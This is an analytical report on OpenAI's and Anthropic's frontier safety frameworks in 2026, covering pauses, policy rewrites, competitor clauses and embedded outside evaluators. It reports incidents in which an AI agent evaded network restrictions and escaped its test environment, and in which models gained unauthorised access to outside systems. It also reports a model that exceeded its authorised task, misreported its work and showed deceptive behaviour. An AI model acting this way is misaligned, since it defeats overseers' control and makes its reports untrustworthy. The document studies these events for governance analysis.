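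The two sides agree on much of what happened. Senior staff in existing teams now handle biological risk and cybersecurity separately. OpenAI says the people responsible for these areas and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team for about five months, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. The two sides disagree about whether a single team still has a view of all the risks.

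OpenAI described the change as streamlining, and made it while preparing to sell shares to the public. The change could also help safety, because people who assess risks from inside an engineering team may understand the models better, and be better able to get problems fixed, than a separate group that writes reports. But they may also find it harder to object when their own colleagues are trying to ship a product.

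The framework did not prevent the reorganisation, but it still worked at least once afterwards, when OpenAI reached its finding on Astra about a week later. OpenAI has not said who made that finding. The old team may have done much of the testing before the change, in which case the finding is little evidence of how well the new arrangement works.

### Why OpenAI is rewriting the framework

Axios reported that OpenAI undertook the rewrite because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that were largely theoretical when the company first described them in 2023. OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing text, with more attention to the settings in which models operate.

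The break-in supports that explanation because it happened during testing, before the framework's main controls apply. But OpenAI announced the rewrite eleven days after its strictest rule first applied to one of its models, so it may also be weakening that rule. Nobody outside the company can tell without seeing the new text.

A company's conduct can also shape its framework. OpenAI isolated its research systems, expanded its monitoring and demanded stronger evidence of alignment during training before it had published any new framework requiring these steps. When the revised text appears, it may mostly record what the company was already doing. That could still be useful, since a written rule is harder to drop quietly than an internal practice.

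### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's second pause also began with an incident. On 20 September an agent that was meant to work offline got round its network restrictions and reached the internet. In the statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, OpenAI said its safety case had assumed that the model could not do this and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI stopped the affected run. It later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

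An automatic shutdown failed during the incident, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after an alert. In August OpenAI had said that its teams should pause the activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm. If this alert was in that group, staff missed the company's new standard by two hours.

The wider pause lasted eleven days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The report also describes a control that OpenAI has since built to cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

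This pause followed the logic of a safety framework, since OpenAI had written down what made its work safe and stopped when that turned out to be false. But OpenAI relied on its safety case, a newer internal process that it presented in November as one of the changes it had made. The published framework could have supported the same decision, because it requires strong security while a company develops a Critical model.

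Public pressure was also high, with lawmakers and technical experts pressing AI companies to slow down. Condon reports that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. Fear of new federal rules seems a weaker explanation, since President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

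A few days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jain said the model had not quite met the company's standard for staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Internal tests had also found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. The model had improved in other ways, such as being less likely to give up on hard tasks (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*).

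The framework has no threshold for any of these faults, yet OpenAI held the model back because of them. In the same month, it released another model that had reached the framework's highest threshold. Shelving the model may be the best evidence that OpenAI will give up a product for safety, but it is poor evidence that the framework caused the decision. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, because customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work.

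### Evidence that would separate the causes

In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that he did not expect a policy like the RSP to make any frontier developer unilaterally pause or slow down significantly. OpenAI's record since then only partly contradicts him. It did stop some work unilaterally, and says this was costly, but incidents prompted both of its general pauses, one of which lasted about two weeks and the other eleven days. The restrictions on Astra come closest to a counterexample.

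A comparison with Anthropic in August is only weak evidence that the frameworks affect behaviour, because the two companies' circumstances differed. Both had found their models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. OpenAI, whose framework still contained a rule about halting development, paused. Anthropic, which had dropped its own promise to pause, did not, saying that the safeguards in a 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. But Axios explains that OpenAI's models had escaped from their test environment, whereas Anthropic had given its models internet access by mistake. OpenAI also had a model that might have reached Critical, and its first pause began before it knew that.

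Dated internal records would be better evidence. The framework deserves much of the credit if OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended restrictions on Astra because of the threshold and executives accepted them for that reason, but little if executives had already decided to slow down and staff cited the framework afterwards. California's lawsuit over the break-in might reveal some of these records.

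The next threshold finding could also help show whether the framework changes what OpenAI does. If a model reached Critical in biology when there had been no recent incident and no lawmaker was asking questions, a halt that set OpenAI back would be hard to explain without the framework. The evidence would be stronger still if the rewritten framework keeps a firm rule about halting, since OpenAI now knows how much such a rule can set it back.

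Anthropic's current policy will test Karnofsky's view that the embarrassment of missing a public goal matters more than the threat of a halt. The policy keeps public goals, in a document called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, but no longer threatens a delay if the company misses them. Completing difficult safety work on schedule will support his view. If Anthropic falls behind on its goals or makes them easier, the threat probably mattered more than he believed.

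## Can one company hold to a safeguard that rivals skip?

A company can hold to a safeguard that its rivals skip if the cost is modest, as Anthropic did with its filters that block questions about weapons. For more expensive safeguards, both Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed themselves exceptions. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3 of its RSP removed the implied promise to stop even if rivals did not, and turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

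### How the competitor clauses widened

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a narrow competitor clause. The company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it.

The second version, from October 2024, set a much lower bar, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer, even an ordinary competitor, passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate. The clause appeared in a footnote, which may be one reason so many readers thought the promise to pause was unconditional.

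OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a clause of its own. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements, on four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
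- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI's trigger is a rival's release, which anyone can see, whereas Anthropic could have acted on a forecast about a rival's unfinished model. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. The third becomes easier to meet as the number of dangerous models on the market grows, because one more adds little risk if a rival's product already gives attackers the same help. The fourth sets OpenAI's minimum safeguards relative to the rival's. If a rival's filters stopped 40% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could cut its own rate from 90% to 45% and still be more protective.

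METR's 2023 proposal would have required a company in this position to admit that its own work was no longer safe, whereas OpenAI has to admit only that it changed its requirements.

### When holding pays

A small game with invented numbers shows why companies want these clauses. Two companies each decide whether to keep or skip a costly safeguard. The table gives one company's payoffs, and the other company faces the same choice.

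| | Rival holds | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company skips** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds. Holding is worth 4*p* on average, because the company gets 4 if the rival holds and nothing otherwise. Skipping is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 2 + *p*. Holding is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must exceed 2/3.

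A company that thinks its rival is 50% likely to hold to the safeguard should therefore skip it, since skipping has an expected value of 2.5 and holding only 2. If the rival then publishes a convincing safety framework and the company raises its estimate to 80%, holding is worth 3.2 and skipping 2.8, so the company should hold. Nobody needs to enforce the rival's promise, because each company does best by holding if it expects the other to hold.

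Suppose the 3 were a 5 because a company that skips alone captures much of the market. Skipping is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* however likely the rival is to hold. Even if the rival is certain to hold, the company gets 5 by skipping and 4 by holding. Both companies therefore skip and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both held. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a company cannot solve it by publishing a promise that reassures its rival.

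A penalty for skipping could solve this problem. With a penalty of *f*, a company does better by holding to the safeguard when *p* is greater than 2 − *f*. A penalty of 1 or less changes nothing. A penalty of 1.5 makes holding the better choice if the rival is more likely than not to hold, and a penalty above 2 makes it the better choice whatever the rival does. The penalty might be a fine, or the embarrassment of breaking a public promise, which Karnofsky thinks gives frameworks much of their force.

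A company might also gain something by keeping a safeguard that its rivals skip. In the original table, raising the payoff for doing so from 0 to 1 lowers the required chance from 2/3 to 1/2. Amodei describes one such effect, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

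The evidence for this is Amodei's experience of hiring. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good cultural fit, which would give other companies a false impression of how much the practice matters. Amodei also concedes that Anthropic's example is most powerful when the company leads the field, and that being ahead speeds up everyone else.

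### Why Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma

Karnofsky does not think the prisoner's dilemma describes the industry. He thinks some companies, which he doesn't name, are not far behind the frontier and would see a leader's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

Karnofsky's objection must rest on more than rivals exploiting a pause, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would do that too. In the dilemma, both companies would welcome an enforceable agreement, because each gets 4 if both hold and 2 if both skip. But a company trying to catch up may prefer the race. If it gets 3 when everyone skips and 2 when everyone holds, the leader's promise to hold if it does gives it no reason to hold. Karnofsky does not set out payoffs, but numbers like these would fit his view.

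Some rivals also disagree about who should decide what is safe. Mistral, which lets its customers choose their own safety controls, told Axios that it saw a risk in a few companies privately making that decision for everyone.

Karnofsky also does not expect a lone pause to alarm governments into acting. He thinks there may be a long period when a company can no longer show its models are safe but cannot convince others they are dangerous. A company that paused during that period would look alarmist, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also suggests that a leading company is better placed to propose a general slowdown than one that has already dropped out. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but does not think anyone can define them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

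Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a somewhat different reason for the change, a "collective action problem" in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this had not yet happened. The difference matters because shared standards and conditional promises might achieve mutual restraint if all companies would prefer it, but somebody has to compel any that prefer to race.

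Anthropic later called for a coordinated and verifiable slowdown but declined to halt on its own, as *Anthropic Warns of AI Losing Human Control, Calls for Global Pause* reported. Its research institute argued that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. A critic quoted in *When AI Builds Itself*, a discussion of the institute's essay, asked Anthropic which less cautious actors it meant.

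The strength of Anthropic's argument depends on which rival would get ahead. Falling behind OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose frameworks resemble Anthropic's, would probably harm safety less than falling behind a company with a framework as loose as xAI's.

### What version 3 changed

The earlier RSP publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

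| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| Helping expert-backed teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Apply protections at least that strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against state-backed theft |
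| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and give access to sensitive assets | Publish the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring in place and the overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe |
| Automated research that fits two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test alignment systematically and obtain outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, the company's own staff and the models' own goals |

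Anthropic still promises to maintain the ASL-3 safeguards it activated in May 2025, and Williams and Freund emphasise that it did not lower any protection already in place. It did weaken its promises about the future. The standard that the old policy set for future security against state-backed thieves now appears only in the right-hand column.

Anthropic also raised its next threshold for automated research. The old threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Once a model reached it, Anthropic would have had to publish an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic no longer promises to produce that document, though its new reports may contain some of the same analysis.

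The rewrite spared Anthropic a judgement that it was finding hard to make, so the timing invites suspicion. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the old threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. This one model cannot have prompted the rewrite, though, because Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy since February 2025.

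Version 3 also omits nuclear and radiological weapons and no longer mentions cyberattacks, which the old policy had listed as an ability under active assessment. Anthropic didn't explain why. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have stopped seeing these risks as likely to end in catastrophe. Leaving out cyberattacks looks more questionable after OpenAI rated Astra Critical in August.

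### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to version 3 sets out when Anthropic would still change course because of its competitors. Two of the appendix's promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the threshold for automated research.

Anthropic promises that if it has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

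If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection and delay its own work until it does.

Anthropic's remaining promise covers individual safeguards. If a rival introduces one that is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so. The company doesn't promise to delay anything in the meantime. Williams and Freund encourage other companies to copy this pledge.

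The promises to delay don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards, the situation that worries people most. In such a race, Anthropic would have neither a clear lead nor evidence that everyone else was safe, so nothing in the appendix would require it to wait.

The old escape clause also released Anthropic in that situation, but the default was different. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less. Now it starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches might produce much the same result if Anthropic had perfect information, but it admits that it often won't know enough to tell which scenario applies. When it is unsure about a rival, it now keeps the weaker safeguards instead of the stronger ones.

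Karnofsky describes the appendix as a signal of intentions and thinks both its benefits and its downsides are fairly small. Firmer promises could commit the company to a costly pause just because it did not know what a competitor was doing.

### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with two kinds of public document. One, the Risk Report, is due every three to six months and covers every publicly available model and any internal model that poses significant additional risk. Unlike a system card, it is supposed to assess the overall danger from the company's models, explain why their benefits justify that danger, and record any departures from the safeguards described in the previous report.

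Anthropic must also be frank about competition in its reports. If it concludes that the risk from the industry is high but continues partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must compare its safeguards with its rivals', explain what it gains by continuing, and describe its efforts to alert the public and secure regulation. In that case, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, whereas normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

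The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them "ambitious but achievable" and says they are not hard commitments. Anthropic promises to grade its progress in public and to try not to weaken goals merely because it cannot reach them. Karnofsky compares this approach to running a race, where a runner trying to beat a personal record may finish faster than one aiming for the world record.

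By 2 April, Anthropic reported that it had met two of the goals by launching its ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. These goals were fairly easy to meet, and meeting them doesn't show that the models have become safer. Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for carrying out the projects, which will be a better test.

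### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company remains free to pause even when no rule requires it to. The appendix to version 3.4 adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises don't cover.

Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

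Version 3.4, from 8 July, added one disclosure requirement and relaxed another. Anthropic must now disclose where it has removed material from a public report. But it can limit the complete report to as few as 200 employees, where before it had to show all staff with regular clearance. The rest of those staff receive a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

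The same update narrowed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other obstacles kept the overall pace the same. It wants to reserve the threshold for the start of dramatic self-improvement. This definition is coherent, but it means AI could take over much of the company's research without triggering the strictest rules.

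The definition may matter soon. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This doesn't establish that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because METR compared two recent years and the threshold uses 2018–2024 as its baseline.

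### The argument over the dropped promise

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risk. Under the old policy, such a release would have drawn intense scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. A pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They doubt there would be the same reaction if Anthropic admitted to high risk in a Risk Report and released the model anyway.

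Williams and Freund changed their minds after considering Anthropic's alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but it believed that it would then be unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could admit that it would not stop alone, and offer something else. Williams and Freund prefer honesty to "commitments that won't be followed in practice", partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

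Their argument about the promise itself is persuasive, but it doesn't show that Anthropic offered enough in exchange. As they point out, the company could have promised minimum staffing or investment for the Roadmap, or required the board to approve any release above a certain level of capability. Neither would have forced it to fall behind a competitor.

Trust is harder to restore, because Anthropic let people believe that its promise was firmer than the footnote allowed, and anyone who relied on it now has reason to doubt the promises in version 3. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits and not assume that a looser rule is a betrayal. That is reasonable for a plan, but a promise is useful to others partly because the company cannot easily reconsider it. In the game above, a framework does little to raise a rival's estimate of *p* if the company can rewrite it whenever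 holding becomes expensive.

Karnofsky replies that revision isn't easy, since this one took about a year. He also thinks a change forced at the last moment would have sent other companies the worse message that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

### Who checks the reports

Anthropic sets the goals in its Roadmap, judges whether it has met them and decides what to remove from its Risk Reports. Williams and Freund call this "grading its own homework". Version 3 requires an outside review only when a report both covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to assess its conclusions.

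Karnofsky defends the late trigger on practical grounds. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information and could damage the company with an unfair verdict that it could not easily rebut in public. Independent reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and might donate to them. He says Anthropic was already arranging a review of its first Risk Report and wanted experience with such reviews before requiring them. He concedes that the requirement should ideally apply somewhat earlier.

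Once a review takes place, the rules for it are fairly strong. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved cannot have close personal relationships with its staff. Reviewers see a nearly complete report and can publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential details. Because of the power the trust gained in April, a review no longer depends entirely on management, although the trust is itself part of Anthropic's governance.

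Self-reporting has produced some admissions. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. They were easy to admit, so the disclosure is weak evidence that the company would be equally open about a serious failure.

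### The MisAnthropic Statement

The dispute reached a wider public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, through *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

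The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, organised the statement. Its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) called the signatories a rare coalition. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and people who rarely agree about AI. Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the technology, while Guillaume Verdon is a prominent advocate of developing it faster. Some signatories, such as xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, have ties to other AI companies.

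The February rewrite is central to the accusation. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, argues that a company cannot convincingly present itself as safe while weakening its earlier commitments, according to *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine Exame. The article also notes that the letter criticises Anthropic's conduct and is not a technical test of its models.

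Anthropic announced version 3 publicly and Karnofsky defended it at length, so it is unfair to say the company made that change "quietly". The description better fits an earlier change. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic recorded the amendment in its public changelog and called it minor, arguing that attackers were more likely to get round a model's safeguards than to steal its weights. Even so, the amendment made the standard easier to meet in the same month that it took effect.

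The center alleges that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI bills in California and New York, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic told reporters in September it had called for regulation for several years. A company can support regulation in general and still oppose particular bills. But Williams and Freund had already found that Anthropic advocated less for regulation than its own reasoning implied it should. If only regulation can solve the collective action problem, a company that cites the problem to excuse itself should be among the most active supporters of strong rules. Amodei's proposals for legislation that autumn partly answered this criticism.

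The physicist Max Tegmark, who signed the statement, raised a different objection in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). He accused Anthropic of driving the race towards self-improving AI while boasting to investors about its competitive advantage. Anthropic's filing for the share sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The company says it cannot stop because others would overtake it, but its own progress is one reason its rivals feel the same way. Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National.

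### Whether rivals followed

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would treat version 3 as permission to weaken their own promises. In July, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found weaker pause commitments at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. This finding is consistent with that fear, but it does not show that Anthropic's rewrite was the cause.

The dates of the published frameworks suggest otherwise in two cases. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks already made allowance for competitors before version 3 appeared, and DeepMind's first update after it was stricter in some respects. OpenAI's planned rewrite will be a better test. If it removes the duty to halt at the Critical level and cites competition as the reason, Anthropic's example will seem to have influenced OpenAI.

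Companies have also dropped bans on military uses of their models one after another. Reviewers in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all had such bans and gradually reversed them between 2024 and 2026. Competition may explain this, but governments were also offering contracts and changing what they asked for.

There is some evidence that rivals copied the Risk Reports. In March, Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. By December, Mowshowitz was praising risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and occasionally Google, and said they often revealed embarrassing or alarming things. But California's law and the European Union's code of practice require similar information, so OpenAI and Google may have been responding to regulators. Mowshowitz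 also doubts that anyone could specify a report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. There is less evidence that anyone has copied the Roadmap.

### Anthropic delays a model on its own

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. The delay, from November to January, would give the company time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Both of OpenAI's general pauses that year had followed incidents.

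If the account is accurate, Anthropic held to a safeguard without waiting for its rivals, nine months after dropping its promise to do so. Amodei called six weeks substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that smaller research projects continued, however, and that Amodei expected them to make up for some of the lost time.

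Outsiders cannot confirm how long the delay was. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that it alone decides when the work is good enough. The company had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in its October filing for the share sale. The post treats this as a reason to believe that some delay occurred, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

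The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. An earlier decision may have hurt the company more. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

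Both delays were short compared with the pause Karnofsky thought the old RSP might require, possibly for years, and no frontier developer has tried such a long pause alone.

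## Did rivals take up the practices offered in late 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI offered their rivals four practices between September and the end of November 2026. By early December, embedded evaluators were the only one that had clearly spread to another developer, and OpenAI's version gives outsiders much less access than its chief executive had promised. No rival appears to have adopted OpenAI's procedure for reporting incidents. The other two offers were less than two weeks old, so it was too early to treat rivals' silence as refusal.

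| Offer | Endorsements | Commitments | Progress by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators (Anthropic, 12 September) | Sam Altman; Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the wider plan | Anthropic and OpenAI | Six METR staff have access inside Anthropic; OpenAI has signed four narrower agreements |
| Public reports of misalignment (OpenAI, 16 September) | No rival on record | OpenAI | OpenAI disclosed a further incident in October |
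| 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones (Anthropic, 30 November) | Too early to tell | Anthropic | The rule was five days old |
| Shared capability thresholds (OpenAI, 22 and 30 November) | Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI | Nobody, because OpenAI has not proposed a figure | OpenAI and Microsoft have published scores |

### The September call to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei asked companies to "pace" the frontier, which meant improving their models slowly enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. Under his three-step plan, companies would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador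 que renunció* (2026) observed that this let others check what Anthropic was doing but did not slow the company down.

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, endorsed variations of the plan within hours. They had probably been thinking about it already. That summer, 1,224 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter about being able to pace frontier AI development, which both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

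Even so, when Altman promised embedded evaluators at OpenAI, he took up a specific practice that a competitor had just proposed. Companies rarely follow each other's example this directly, at least in words.

Musk agreed to less. He later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would do little about Amodei's main worry, which is what models do inside a company while they help build their successors.

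There is no public sign that xAI or Google DeepMind has promised evaluators the kind of access Amodei described. Both have had twelve weeks, which was enough time for OpenAI to negotiate and sign its agreements. It is therefore fairer to say that they have not taken up the practice so far than that it is too early to tell.

### METR inside Anthropic

Under the demanding standard Amodei set, evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could speak directly to employees and publish without the company's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable.

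The negotiations were harder than the essay suggested. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible, and announced its terms later that week. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries the Reuters report, describes three tiers of access:

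- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public.
- The third adds access like an employee's, with similar publication rights.

METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Work with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is at an early stage.

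METR's terms come close to what Amodei promised. But Mowshowitz thinks the commitment has "not entirely survived contact with reality" at either company, because even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to protect.

METR's November report on how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows how much redactions can matter. METR began that project before the evaluator programme and separately from it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible and will apply to much of what the embedded team sees. The main test of the promise to keep redactions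 narrow will therefore come when that team publishes something Anthropic would prefer to withhold.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, the day California sued it over the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
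| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, with a broader study of monitoring still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

This is a substantial increase in access. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The new assessors can see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo's agreement also includes the protection Amodei proposed, which bars OpenAI from demanding a redaction simply because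 a finding is unfavourable.

But the assessors have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to staff. Apollo's team may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

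Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers know that evidence is missing, but an employee who wants to report a problem still has to rely on the company to confirm it if Apollo cannot.

Amodei also wanted evaluators to verify that a company follows its safety commitments, but none of OpenAI's four has that task. Someone with that task might have helped settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which depended partly on evidence that only OpenAI held.

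Three safety researchers say OpenAI is retreating from Altman's pledge. The company had recently dismissed them, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The researchers may hold a grievance over their dismissal, but the published terms support what they say about access.

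Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of its scope. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. The article's objection also applies to some degree to Anthropic, since both companies choose their evaluators.

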